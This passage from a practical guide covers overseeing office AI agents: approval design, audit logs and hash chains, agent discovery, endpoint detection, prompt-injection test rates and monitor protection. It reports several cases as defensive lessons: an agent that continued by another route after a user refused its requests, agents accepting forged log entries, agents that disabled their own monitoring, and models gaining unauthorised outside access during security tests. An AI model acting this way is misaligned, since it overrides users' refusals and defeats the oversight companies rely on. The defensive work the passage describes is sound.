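A request to change the forecast should identify the workbook and show the old and new values of each cell that would change. As with requests for more access, these details should come from the tool call and the company's records, not from the agent.

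Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether and how an action can be undone, because practitioners already consider this when they decide. For example, deleting a file is less risky if the company has a backup.

Showing both time zones also helps when a person's other checks can't reveal an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents whose work could contain hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected results, but these checks often couldn't have revealed the defect. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, although their success at finding defects did. The finance manager could likewise read the email three times and find nothing wrong if the request doesn't show the time in the client's location.

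The request also needs more than one way to say no. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether this complied with the refusals. A manager who refuses to let the agent email the forecast may also want to rule out sharing a link to it, so the request could offer one option to refuse only this action and another to also refuse any other way of achieving the same result.

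### The "Minimal Oversight" rule

The calculation for a single request doesn't show how to divide limited reviewing time among many kinds of work. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a rule for the share of each kind of work, α, that an agent should handle under review:

α = min(α_max, (λ/2) × σ × √(σ(1 − σ)))

Here σ is the agent's success rate before anyone corrects its work. The ceiling α_max rises with σ, and λ is set so that the work as a whole meets a quality target. Below the ceiling, the share is highest for work that the agent gets right 75% of the time. The share is about 77% of that peak for work with a 50% success rate, and about 64% for work with a 95% success rate. Azevedo reasons that people reviewing very poor work redo most of it, while people reviewing very good work rarely find anything to correct.

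Azevedo also calculates the smallest share of outputs that people must review to reach a target:

(target − σ) / ((1 − σ) × c)

If the target is 80%, the agent's success rate is 55% and reviewers catch 65% of errors, they need to check about 85% of the outputs. With the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, the formula gives more than 400%, so checking every output wouldn't be enough. In that case, Azevedo advises against delegating the work until the company has a better agent or better review, or has split the work into parts the agent can handle.

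Good reviewing can also make an agent look better than it is, an effect Azevedo calls masking. If an agent gets two-thirds of its emails right and reviewers correct 70% of the rest, 90% of the emails that go out are right. A company that looks only at sent mail might conclude that the agent is ready to work alone. Azevedo therefore recommends measuring success before and after correction.

The masking calculation is useful as it stands, but the allocation rule is too limited to set a company's approval policy. It counts each output as right or wrong, so a typo in an internal note matters as much as a leaked forecast. It assumes a constant catch rate, but the rate in Anthropic's test fell sharply as sessions went on. It also assumes that the steps of a task fail independently, but an agent that picks the wrong client's review will probably email the wrong client too. Azevedo tested the theory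 mainly in simulations built on the same assumptions, and didn't compare it with other strong methods of allocating review.

### Protection or formality

Under Microsoft's goals for Windows agents, users should approve all requests for their data and all actions the agents take. Yan's results give this some support, since people who were asked to approve every action blocked the most overreach. Frequent approval requests also give employees a chance to correct a misunderstanding before it affects later steps.

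Critics regard much of the human approval of agent actions as a formality. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* takes that view in its title, but it describes the evidence as more nuanced than a claim that nobody reviews anything. Anthropic argues that people don't need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters.

Frequent approval requests can also shift blame to the person who approves them. If the finance manager approves the email with the wrong time after looking at it for eight seconds, the log will show that the manager authorised it, but not that this was the sixtieth request of the day or that the company chose a system that required approval so often. OpenAI holds the person or organisation that deployed the agent responsible for the outcome. Whatever the law requires, a company shouldn't treat a click as proof of careful review when it gave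 the employee too little time or information for one.

The evidence favours asking a person only before actions that are hard to undo or that reach people outside the company. There might not be many of these. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. But nearly half of all the actions studied were software engineering, and an office agent that sends email all day would take a higher share of irreversible ones.

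A company can test whether its own approvals work by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. IT can tell staff in advance that tests will happen, then occasionally insert a plainly wrong request, such as an email to an unknown address, that does nothing if approved. The share of these test requests that people refuse is a direct estimate of c in the calculation. If it is close to zero, the company needs fewer approval requests or a different control.

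## Recording what agents do

The finance manager's client in New York joins Friday's review five hours late because the agent's email gave the new time as 10:00 without saying it meant London time. The manager barely remembers the email, so an investigator has to find out who authorised it, which agent sent it and what changed as a result. OpenAI advises companies to keep enough evidence to answer those three questions about any consequential action. An audit trail provides that evidence by linking the answers to each action.

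Few companies seem to have a complete record of what their agents do. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Strata, which sells identity software, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. Surapani and colleagues, who cite the survey, call the missing link the attribution gap. An action in this gap comes from a known agent with a valid credential and passes every check, but nobody can connect it to a task that a person authorised.

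### What a record should contain

| Field | What it tells the investigator | Value for the client email |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Whose authority the agent used | The finance manager |
| Task | What the person asked for | T-481, "move Thursday's client review" |
| Approval | Who allowed this particular action, and how | The manager, eight seconds after the request appeared |
| Policy decision | Which rule allowed or refused it | One email to the client on the invitation: allowed |
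| Agent and version | Which software acted | The office agent, with its model and configuration numbers |
| Tool and arguments | What the agent tried to do | Send mail; new time "Friday 10:00" |
| Target | What or whom the action affected | The client's address |
| Result | What happened | The mail service accepted message M-9034 |
| Time | The order of events | Tuesday, 16:42:08 |
| Shared identifier | Which other records concern the same action | T-481-07 |

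The approval field has to distinguish between kinds of approval. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork's event stream shows whether the user approved a tool action, rejected it or had already given permission. When the auto mode classifier decides a call, a separate field records its verdict. If a log contained only the word "approved", an investigator might blame the manager for the classifier's decision. The log should also record how long the approval request was on screen.

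An agent's name doesn't identify its version. Within days, the vendor may replace the model, and the company may change the instructions or add a connector. The record therefore needs a reference to a saved copy of the configuration in use at the time.

Surapani and colleagues also recommend recording what the tools returned, since that information may have influenced later steps. For the client email, this would include the calendar entries and messages the agent read first. They recommend recording the chain of delegation at the time of the call too. If a scheduling sub-agent sent the email, the record should name the sub-agent and the agent that gave it the job.

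Refused actions need records too. A series of blocked emails to an unknown address may be the only sign that the client's thread contains a planted instruction.

### Comparing three sources

No single system can fill in all these fields reliably, so an investigator compares three.

| Source | What it shows best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The request, the tool call and the approval | Actions by scripts, and whether a reported success was real |
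| Operating system | Which programs ran, which files they changed and where they connected | The purpose of an action, the content of encrypted connections and work done in the cloud |
| Receiving service | Which request it accepted and what changed | Why the agent made the request, and attempts stopped before they reached the service |

OpenAI divides the evidence slightly differently. It uses the harness to explain purpose and the endpoint to show the machine's condition, but its third source is an access gateway, which checks requests on their way to a service. A gateway can show that the agent tried to send an email with the manager's authority, but the investigator needs the mail service's record to confirm that the email went out.

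If the agent's harness runs on the manager's laptop, the three records of the email might look like this:

| | Harness | Operating system | Mail service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 16:42:08 | 16:42:08 | 16:42:09 |
| Identity | Finance manager, through the office agent | The agent's Windows account | Finance manager, with the office agent as actor |
| Action | Called the mail tool with the text "Friday 10:00" | Process 5120 opened an encrypted connection | Accepted one message with no attachments |
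| Target | The client's address | The mail service's server | The client's address |
| Decision | Recipient rule passed; manager approved at 16:42:07 | Container policy allowed the connection | Token valid |
| Result | Service returned M-9034 | Connection closed normally | Delivered to the client's mail server |
| Identifiers | T-481-07, M-9034, process 5120 | Process 5120 | T-481-07, M-9034 |

The harness creates the identifier T-481-07 before the call and sends it with the request, and the mail service stores it. Some services don't keep outside identifiers, so the harness can save the message number they return instead. The operating system can't read either identifier inside an encrypted connection, so the investigator matches the system's record by process number and time, which works only if the clocks agree.

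Here the three records agree. The agent sent one email to the right person, and the mistake is in the text, which the manager approved. The evidence suggests an ordinary error that the manager missed in review.

Mismatches between the records can reveal more than matches. If the mail service shows two messages and the harness shows one, the extra message may have been sent through a browser or a script. If the harness recorded a successful send but the mail service has no such message, the client probably never received it.

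Claude Cowork links events within the harness by giving each one a "prompt.id", which identifies the user prompt that triggered it. An investigator can use this to retrieve everything the agent did in response to a prompt. Anthropic also numbers the events in a session, but the numbering restarts when an interrupted session resumes. Sorting by number alone could put an email before its approval, so Anthropic advises sorting by time first. The mail service doesn't automatically receive the prompt.id, so the company still has to link the mail service's records to the agent's events.

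### Detecting edits with a hash chain

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes to its entries. One common design uses a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short value. Even a small change to the text gives a different value, and with a secure function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value.

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

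h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry, h_(i−1) is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and || joins the entry and the hash end to end. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash.

In a toy version small enough to check by hand, a two-digit code represents each entry, the starting value is 17, and H divides the joined number by 97 and returns the remainder.

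| Entry | Code | Joined number | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent asks to email the client | 31 | 1731 | 82 |
| 2. The manager approves one recipient | 42 | 8242 | 94 |
| 3. The mail service accepts the email | 58 | 9458 | 49 |

Suppose someone edits entry 2 to suggest that the manager approved two recipients, which changes its code to 43. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 8243, with a remainder of 95. The log contains 94, so the auditor can detect the edit. If the editor also replaces the 94 with 95, the third entry no longer matches, because its joined number becomes 9558, which leaves a remainder of 52 instead of 49.

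This function is unsuitable for a real log because it has only 97 possible values, compared with 2^256 for SHA-256. A forger could easily find an edit that produces the right value.

The hash chain shows whether someone changed an entry after it was written, but not whether the entry was true. If the harness records that it emailed the client when it emailed someone else, the false entry still gets a valid hash. An event that the harness never records also leaves no break in the chain.

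Removing the last entry also goes unnoticed. Without entry 3, the log ends at 94 and both remaining hashes are correct, so it looks as if the email never reached the mail service.

Someone with full control of the log can also recalculate every hash after an edit. In the toy example, changing the final hash to 52 as well makes the whole altered log consistent.

A copy of the latest hash, kept on another system, reveals both the removal and the rewrite. If the copy reads "entry 3, hash 49", a log that ends at entry 2 or at hash 52 can't be the original. Surapani and colleagues mention public transparency logs and ledgers as places to keep such copies, but a server with a different administrator may be enough for an office. The copy protects only the entries that existed when the company made it. If the company copies the hash every ten minutes, someone could still rewrite up to ten minutes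 of activity.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's control

The agent shouldn't write the only record of its work. A mistaken agent may record what it planned to do instead of what it did, and an attacker who takes over the agent could erase the evidence. Li and colleagues' tests of coding agents showed that an agent may also accept a forged entry in its own session record as real. According to Surapani and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

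The harness can send each event immediately to a collector on another machine, using a credential that can add events but can't read or delete them. Anthropic recommends a send-only credential for collectors that receive events from Cowork's cloud sessions. For sessions on the user's computer, the program that sends the events normally runs there too, so anyone who controls the computer could stop or falsify events before it sends them.

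Cowork's transcripts don't have this weakness, because Anthropic records them on its servers as requests reach the model. For sessions on the user's computer, however, Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that they cover only the exchange with the model, not what happened on the machine. The software on the computer can also supply earlier messages as conversation history. If Anthropic can't match one of Claude's supposed replies to a response it captured, it marks the message as unverified.

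Digital signatures strengthen a record, but Surapani and colleagues warn against reading too much into them. A signature proves that whoever held a private key signed the record, but no amount of cryptography can prove that the manager understood and intended every consequence of asking the agent to move a review. An approval that shows the exact email is better evidence of intent, provided the manager had time to read it.

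The agent's own explanation is even weaker evidence. If the investigator asks why it left out the time zone, the model will generate a plausible answer from the conversation so far, but nothing checks that answer against the computation that produced the email. If a planted instruction influenced the agent, it may also influence the explanation.

An investigator can treat the explanation as a lead and check it against what the agent had read before it acted. Surapani and colleagues describe a research system called PCAS that records, as the agent works, how each step depends on earlier ones, and can rerun selected steps. To find out whether an attachment caused an email, an investigator could rerun the step several times with the attachment and several times without it. One run of each is not enough because a model may choose differently even when nothing has changed.

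### What current products record

| Product | What the company can retrieve | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Windows agent accounts, in preview | Local activity under the agent's own account | Doesn't explain the purpose |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The files Copilot used for an answer | Different record type from a person opening a file |
| Claude Cowork event stream | Tool calls, approvals and errors | No prompts or tool inputs by default |
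| Claude Cowork transcripts | Prompts, responses, tool calls and results | Enterprise plans only; no images |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Runs, connector calls, messages and configuration | OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days |

On Windows, a separate agent account makes local records much easier to interpret. Microsoft announced in *Preparing for what's next* (2025) that administrators would be able to observe what agents do under these accounts with their existing event log tools. Windows' built-in layer for local connectors also supports auditing. Microsoft planned to add the functions of Sysmon, which records activity such as new processes and network connections in detail. IT still has to decide what to record, because Windows doesn't log every opened file by default.

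Microsoft also says that agents must produce logs and that Windows should be able to verify their actions with a tamper-evident audit log. This is a design principle for a preview feature, so a company shouldn't assume that its existing Windows logs meet it.

Anthropic offers three kinds of record. Claude's audit logs show what administrators and members do, but not the content of conversations. An export of these logs covers only the past 180 days and identifies chats only by number. Cowork's event stream uses OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data, and is available on Team and Enterprise plans once an administrator chooses a destination. Companies can retrieve transcripts for audits and legal requests through the Compliance API. The API's coverage of Cowork is in beta for Enterprise customers, and Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*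 presented it as closing a gap in what their teams could see.

If the errand runs as a scheduled task in the cloud, the event stream contains only metadata, whatever the company's settings. It shows that the mail tool ran and succeeded, but not the address or text the agent used, which the transcript can supply. For such a run, the session belongs to an agent, and another field identifies the person who started it. No field contains the scheduled task's name, so the company has to work out which scheduled task the session came from.

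Transcripts omit information that an investigator may need, including the model's private reasoning and all images. If an agent operates the screen, the investigator may see that it clicked a button but not what was on the screen. For sessions on the user's computer, transcripts also omit the standing instructions and the definitions of the available tools. They show which model produced each response, but the company needs its own record of the rest of the configuration. By default, Anthropic cuts each tool input or text result to 10,000 bytes, so the investigator may have to request the longer version to see the end of an email thread.

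The company has to turn on the Compliance API before it needs the evidence. While the API is off, Anthropic doesn't capture transcripts of Cowork sessions on employees' computers, and it warns that the missing transcripts can't be added later.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes logs of shared agents that run in ChatGPT or Slack. The logs record when an agent requests a connector call and when the call completes, which helps investigators tell attempted calls from completed ones. Companies can also retrieve a trace of each run, the agent's full configuration and every change to it. These records make the version field much easier to fill in than Cowork's transcripts do.

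In Slack, however, these agents generally use shared connections or ones set up by the agent's builder. A calendar service may therefore record the connection's account even though another employee started the run. The investigator needs OpenAI's run record to identify that employee.

OpenAI aims to include 99% of events in the logs within 30 minutes, which is soon enough for most investigations but slow for an alert. The system may deliver an event more than once, so the company receiving the logs has to remove duplicates by event number. Otherwise, one email could look like two.

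OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes the log platform for Enterprise and Edu workspaces as immutable and append-only, but the logs disappear after 30 days unless the customer downloads them. A company can hash each file when it arrives to show later that its copy hasn't changed, though the hash can't show whether the file was complete when it arrived.

The overview dates from April, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, so companies that use ChatGPT Work should test its logging separately. ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that browses websites, stores screenshots with the user's chats. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat also deletes its screenshots, so an employee under investigation may be able to remove this evidence.

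### The missing Copilot entries

An audit log can be wrong even if nobody has edited it. In 2025, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot meant that it could read a file and summarise it for an employee without the log identifying the file. The wording of the employee's request could cause the omission.

Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed the problem on 4 July while testing software that used the audit log. Korman describes what followed in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Korman reported the fault to Microsoft, which said a full fix would be in place on 17 August. Microsoft rated the fault "important" but didn't give it a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. On 14 August, Microsoft told Korman it had no plans to notify customers.

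Korman also learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the problem a year earlier. heise's *AI assistant* reported that Microsoft had known about the fault for months before fixing it. On 22 August, *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Redmond, 2025) confirmed that new records included details of the SharePoint files Copilot had consulted.

The size of the gap is unclear. Korman warned that any company using Copilot before 18 August might have an incomplete log, but did not say how often the fault occurred. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that nobody had reported direct harm. Such harm would be hard to find because the missing entries are the ones an investigator would use to look for it.

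A hash chain wouldn't have helped because the missing file names never entered the log. A second source might have, but when Copilot reads a file for someone, Microsoft records a "CopilotInteraction" event instead of the "FileAccessed" event it records when a person opens the file. Korman considers this correct because the employee didn't open the file directly, but it meant that no ordinary file-access entry existed to reveal the omission.

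Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, lets administrators search these records. Even when logging works properly, a search limited to "FileAccessed" events would miss files that employees read through Copilot. To check for omissions, IT can put a harmless test file in SharePoint, ask Copilot about it in several ways and see whether each request appears in the log. The same test works for Copilot Cowork if IT adds a test email or calendar change. Both tests are worth repeating after major updates, because Microsoft can change the service without the customer doing anything.

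### How much content to keep

Recording full content makes investigations much easier. Metadata can show that the agent emailed the client at 16:42, but an investigator needs the text to see that the time zone was missing. But complete transcripts also put copies of the forecast, the client's messages and the manager's private requests in one place. Surapani and colleagues describe such logs as a high-value target for attackers.

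Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in Cowork transcripts, so an employee who asks an agent to reschedule a meeting around a hospital appointment may disclose a medical matter to whoever reads the log. Redmond considers complete records a good thing but notes that they create work for the lawyer who has to produce them in a court case.

Collecting only metadata reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Cowork's event stream always includes the paths of connected folders, and a folder name like "Redundancies March" is revealing by itself. The stream also includes error messages from Anthropic's servers, which can repeat part of a request. In Anthropic's own service, every event includes the user's email address. Anthropic suggests filtering or redacting such details at the collector. An audit trail with every name removed couldn't show who did what, so a company could replace names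 with consistent codes and let only investigators see the key.

Storage is a smaller problem for text than for images. If the agents of 1,000 employees each make 50 tool calls a day and each record takes 20 kilobytes, the log grows by about one gigabyte a day. Saving a 500-kilobyte screenshot with every call would add 25 gigabytes a day.

OpenAI recommends keeping references and details of decisions while limiting the content that a company collects. Surapani and colleagues suggest fuller records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. For an office, the two ideas could lead to rules like these, with periods chosen only as examples:

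| Material | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Core fields of each record | Keep for at least a year |
| Sent emails and edited files | Keep a reference and a hash; leave the originals where they are |
| Prompts and tool results | Encrypt, and delete after 90 days unless an investigation needs them |
| Screenshots | Save only for failed actions and those that need approval; delete after 30 days |
| Passwords and tokens | Remove before storage |

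Deleting content can break a hash chain. If an entry contains the full text of an email, removing the text changes the entry, and the hashes no longer match. The company can avoid this by putting only a hash of the email in the chain and storing the text elsewhere. It can then delete the text on schedule, and the chain will still verify. Short or predictable text, such as a salary figure, needs a keyed hash, because with an ordinary hash someone could try likely values until one matched.

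Unless the law sets a minimum period, the company should base retention on how long problems take to surface. It can join records from several systems only while all of them still exist. If the client complains after six weeks, OpenAI's log of the run will be gone unless the company downloaded it, even if the mail service still has the email. Anthropic keeps transcripts of Cowork sessions on employees' computers for six years by default, but the company can set a different period of at least 30 days. Cloud sessions have no default period. In organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for US health data, transcripts of sessions on employees' computers are kept for no more than 30 days.

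Anthropic's retention setting applies to the whole organisation, so if one department needs a short period, every department gets it. Lengthening the period later doesn't restore deleted content. A department that needs to keep records longer has to export them before they are deleted and protect the copies itself.

Employees should know what the company records and who can read it. In ChatGPT Enterprise, for instance, an employee can lock a chat with a PIN, but its messages still appear in the compliance logs. A company can require two people to authorise access to the recorded content and can log that access, as OpenAI does with requests to its compliance system. It should decide in advance whether managers may use agent logs to judge performance, since doing so would give employees a reason to move their work to tools the company can't see.

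## Finding agents on company devices and spotting harmful activity

An audit trail covers only the agents that a company knows about. If someone on the finance manager's team downloads an agent and signs in with a personal account, IT hasn't limited its permissions and gets no record of its work. IT has to find such agents and also notice when an approved agent does something harmful.

### Where to look for unapproved agents

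| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Software inventory | Programs installed on managed devices, with publisher and version | Programs that run without installation; anything on personal devices |
| Running processes | Agents at work, including ones that nobody formally installed | Agents that are idle during the check; agents that run inside a general-purpose program such as Python |
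| Browser extensions | Add-ons that can read and change web pages | Extensions in a browser that IT doesn't manage; agents built into the browser itself |
| Connector settings | Services the agent can use, such as mail or file storage | Connectors the employee set up in an online account; whether the agent has ever used them |
| Network traffic | Connections to AI providers | Models that run on the device; whether a connection carries a chat or an agent's work |

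A good software inventory records more than program names. According to *Microsoft Intune Adds Local AI Agent Inventory*, Intune also records how and where an agent was installed, whether it is available to one user or everyone on the PC, and which process hosts it. The host process can reveal an agent that runs inside another program.

Network traffic is hard to interpret when a company allows chatbots but not agents, because both may connect to the same provider. A steady stream of requests while the employee is at lunch suggests an agent, but other software also runs unattended.

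All five methods can miss a remote agent that an employee connects to the company mailbox from a phone, so IT should also check which apps employees have authorised in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace. That check won't find an agent that works through an employee's browser session.

### What Defender and Agent 365 can find

Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's device security product, combines several of these methods. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) announced in October that Defender could discover more than 50 supported agents and MCP servers on Windows and macOS. Many are coding tools, but the list also includes ChatGPT Desktop, Claude Desktop and Microsoft's Copilot app. Defender recognises agents by observing their activity, so an agent that an employee installed but never ran may not appear.

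For each agent, the inventory shows the device, the user account, the version and any connectors Defender detected. Microsoft's June documentation also lists an auto-approve status, which can help IT decide which agents to check first. For example, an agent that acts without asking on a payroll clerk's laptop deserves attention before one that waits for approval.

Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders on one laptop is a single entry. If the same employee used it on a second computer, there would be two entries. Defender also maps the resources an agent could reach, based on its user's permissions. The map may overstate what an agent in a tightly restricted container can reach, and it doesn't show which resources the agent has opened.

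Discovery works only on devices that report to Defender. According to the June documentation, it required Defender Antivirus to be the active antivirus program and was unavailable in government and national clouds. Miller (2026) adds in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* that companies using another vendor's endpoint detection product can't use these features. Even on a covered device, the sensor may have stopped communicating. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes a new dashboard for sensor health that addresses this problem.

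Licensing is another limit. Digital Matters' *Defender AI Agent Discovery* (2026) compared Microsoft's announcements with its documentation in late November.

| Function | Licence | Status on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent inventory, connectors and searches | Defender for Endpoint Plan 2, which Microsoft 365 E5 and E7 include | Generally available |
| Risk ratings and recommendations | Microsoft 365 E7, or Agent 365 with Plan 2 | Described alongside the inventory |
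| Runtime protection, which inspects an agent's activity as it works | Plan 2, Microsoft 365 E5 or E7, or Agent 365 | Generally available according to the announcement; still a preview in the documentation |
| Local agents page in the Microsoft 365 admin centre | Microsoft 365 E3 with Intune, plus enrolment in the Frontier early-access programme | Public preview |

Smaller companies often have Microsoft 365 Business Premium, which includes a more limited version of Defender. Digital Matters found no confirmation that agent discovery works with Business Premium and advises companies to assume that it doesn't.

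Agent 365 is meant to give IT, device managers and security staff the same list of local agents. When the service launched in May, its "Shadow AI" page could find only one local agent, OpenClaw, and could block common ways of running it (Microsoft, 2026).

According to AdminDroid, the page worked only on Windows devices enrolled in Intune, so it usually wouldn't cover an employee's own laptop. Discovery of unapproved agents in the Agent 365 registry was still in preview in November, as were Intune rules that mark a device as non-compliant if it has an unapproved agent.

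Other security vendors make broader claims. According to IDM's *BeyondTrust Module Polices AI Agents*, BeyondTrust says its product discovers every AI assistant and agent on a company's endpoints, including those installed without approval, and blocks harmful actions before they happen. The product was in private beta at the time, and IDM did not report a miss rate or false alarm rate. A buyer can test the discovery claim by putting several agents on test machines, including an obscure one and one that runs without installation, and counting how many the product finds.

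### How endpoint detection works

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software looks for signs of an attack in what programs do on a device. It works roughly like this:

1. A sensor on the device records events such as programs starting, files changing and network connections opening.
2. The sensor sends these events to a central service, which links them by process, user and time.
3. The service compares the linked events with known attacks, rules about suspicious behaviour and the device's usual activity.
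4. If something matches, the service raises an alert for an analyst or blocks the activity automatically.

This works well against an unknown program that starts encrypting files, but less well when a planted instruction leads the finance manager's agent to email the forecast to a stranger. The sensor records a permitted program opening a workbook and connecting to the company's mail service, and it would record the same events if the manager had asked the agent to send the forecast to an auditor. As *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* points out, prompt injection usually isn't visible as a malicious file.

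An agent's legitimate work can also look like an attack. Agents open files faster than people do and may run scheduled tasks at three in the morning. A rule that flags speed or unusual hours will keep flagging them, so IT needs a separate baseline of normal activity for agents. This baseline is much easier to establish when the agent has its own account.

### Signals that add context

| Signal | What it adds | What can go wrong |
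|---|---|---|
| Process ancestry, the record of which program started which | Separates a script the agent launched from one the employee launched | The agent may use a program that is already running, so no new process appears |
| Agent tag | Identifies the agent's activity in a session it shares with the employee | Doesn't show whether the activity is harmful |
| Assigned task | Shows when an action has no connection to the errand | A vague request makes many actions look relevant |
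| Sequence of actions | Connects steps that look harmless separately | Ordinary bulk work can follow the same pattern |

Suppose an agent running the finance manager's errand reads 300 files in ten minutes and then sends a large attachment outside the company. Each step might not trigger an alert on its own, but the errand requires only a handful of files and no attachment. The same sequence would be normal for an agent collecting evidence for the annual audit, so the alert rule has to take the task into account.

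A rule about mass reading would miss the leaked forecast, which involves one file and one email. A better rule for that case flags any session that combines outside text, sensitive data and an outgoing message, a combination that Parkinson and colleagues would forbid. But an agent that answers clients' questions about their invoices may combine all three many times a day, and an analyst would have to review every alert.

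Defender's runtime protection adds context by inspecting the agent's work directly. jeffreyappel.nl's *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* describes hooks as commands or checks that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. If an agent offers hooks, Defender can use them to inspect the user's prompt, each tool request before it runs and each result afterwards. It can then examine a planted instruction before the agent acts on it, instead of finding only the resulting email. For some agents without hooks, Defender inspects network traffic. Microsoft said in October that coverage varied by agent, so an office agent in the inventory may not have runtime protection.

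### How often agents follow planted instructions

Measured success rates for prompt injection fell sharply during 2026, at least for Anthropic's models. VentureBeat reported the February results for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the results for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
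| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, without safeguards | 17.8% on a single attempt; 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

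The number of attempts matters because an attacker can keep rewording the text. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 86% of attackers would succeed within ten tries. The actual success rate was below 86% even after 200 tries, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted almost every attempt. An average rate can therefore hide a particular task on which the agent fails repeatedly.

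Results also depend on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a good result for a coding agent doesn't show that the same model is safe when it operates a screen.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and real attackers may find methods the test didn't include. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. It also describes Opus 5.5 as more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

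The table has no measured rate for an agent that manages a mailbox, where any outsider can send the agent text by email. A company can measure the rate for its own agent by sending messages to a test mailbox with a harmless planted instruction, such as adding a particular word to the reply. It should vary the wording and repeat the test after each model update.

Detectors also make mistakes. The safeguards around Opus 4.6 lowered attackers' success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter, but attackers still got through more than half the time. Anthropic's auto mode classifier did much better on dangerous coding commands, missing 11% in one test. Both results measure only what the detectors missed, and a company also needs to know how often a detector flags harmless work.

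### What a 1% false alarm rate means

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and ten of them are harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of all actions that are harmful, d is the share of harmful actions that the detector catches, and f is the false alarm rate. Harmful actions are so rare that f affects the result far more than d does. Even a detector that caught all ten harmful actions would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

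| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share that are real | Analysts' time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% | 9 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% | 1.6 hours |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the company would need ten or eleven full-time analysts to read the alerts, and the analysts would probably start dismissing them, as people do with approval requests. Automatic blocking avoids the queue of alerts, but false alarms then interrupt work. If an errand takes 20 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector will interrupt about 18% of harmless errands. Defender has an audit mode that records detections without blocking anything, so a company can measure its false alarm rate before it turns on blocking.

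A second check can shorten the queue. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about eight real and ten false alerts remain each day, and one more attack is missed. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both flag the finance department's month-end reports as data theft, the second check removes few of those false alarms.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The first stage looked only for internet access, so the 1.9% isn't a false alarm rate for harm. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about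 and no others of similar or worse severity. A broad filter can leave a lot of material for the next stage. At one minute per transcript, one person would have needed more than 70 working years to review what the first stage flagged.

An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Likewise, a company's detector can't flag activity on a laptop that never sends it any events.

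### Keeping monitoring out of the agent's reach

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). Monitoring settings therefore have to be kept where the agent can't change them.

On office PCs, administrators should set the monitoring policy centrally, and neither the agent's account nor the employee's should be able to change it. Hooks need particular care because they may depend on the agent's settings files, which the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested could sometimes edit. The company should manage hooks centrally where the product allows it and use containment to block changes to those files.

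Agents that work for IT staff are the hardest case, because an administrator's session may include the right to change security policy. Such an agent needs a separate account without that right. The central service should also raise an alert when a sensor stops reporting while the device is still using company services such as email, since this shows that the device isn't just switched off.

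## Stopping an agent and withdrawing its access

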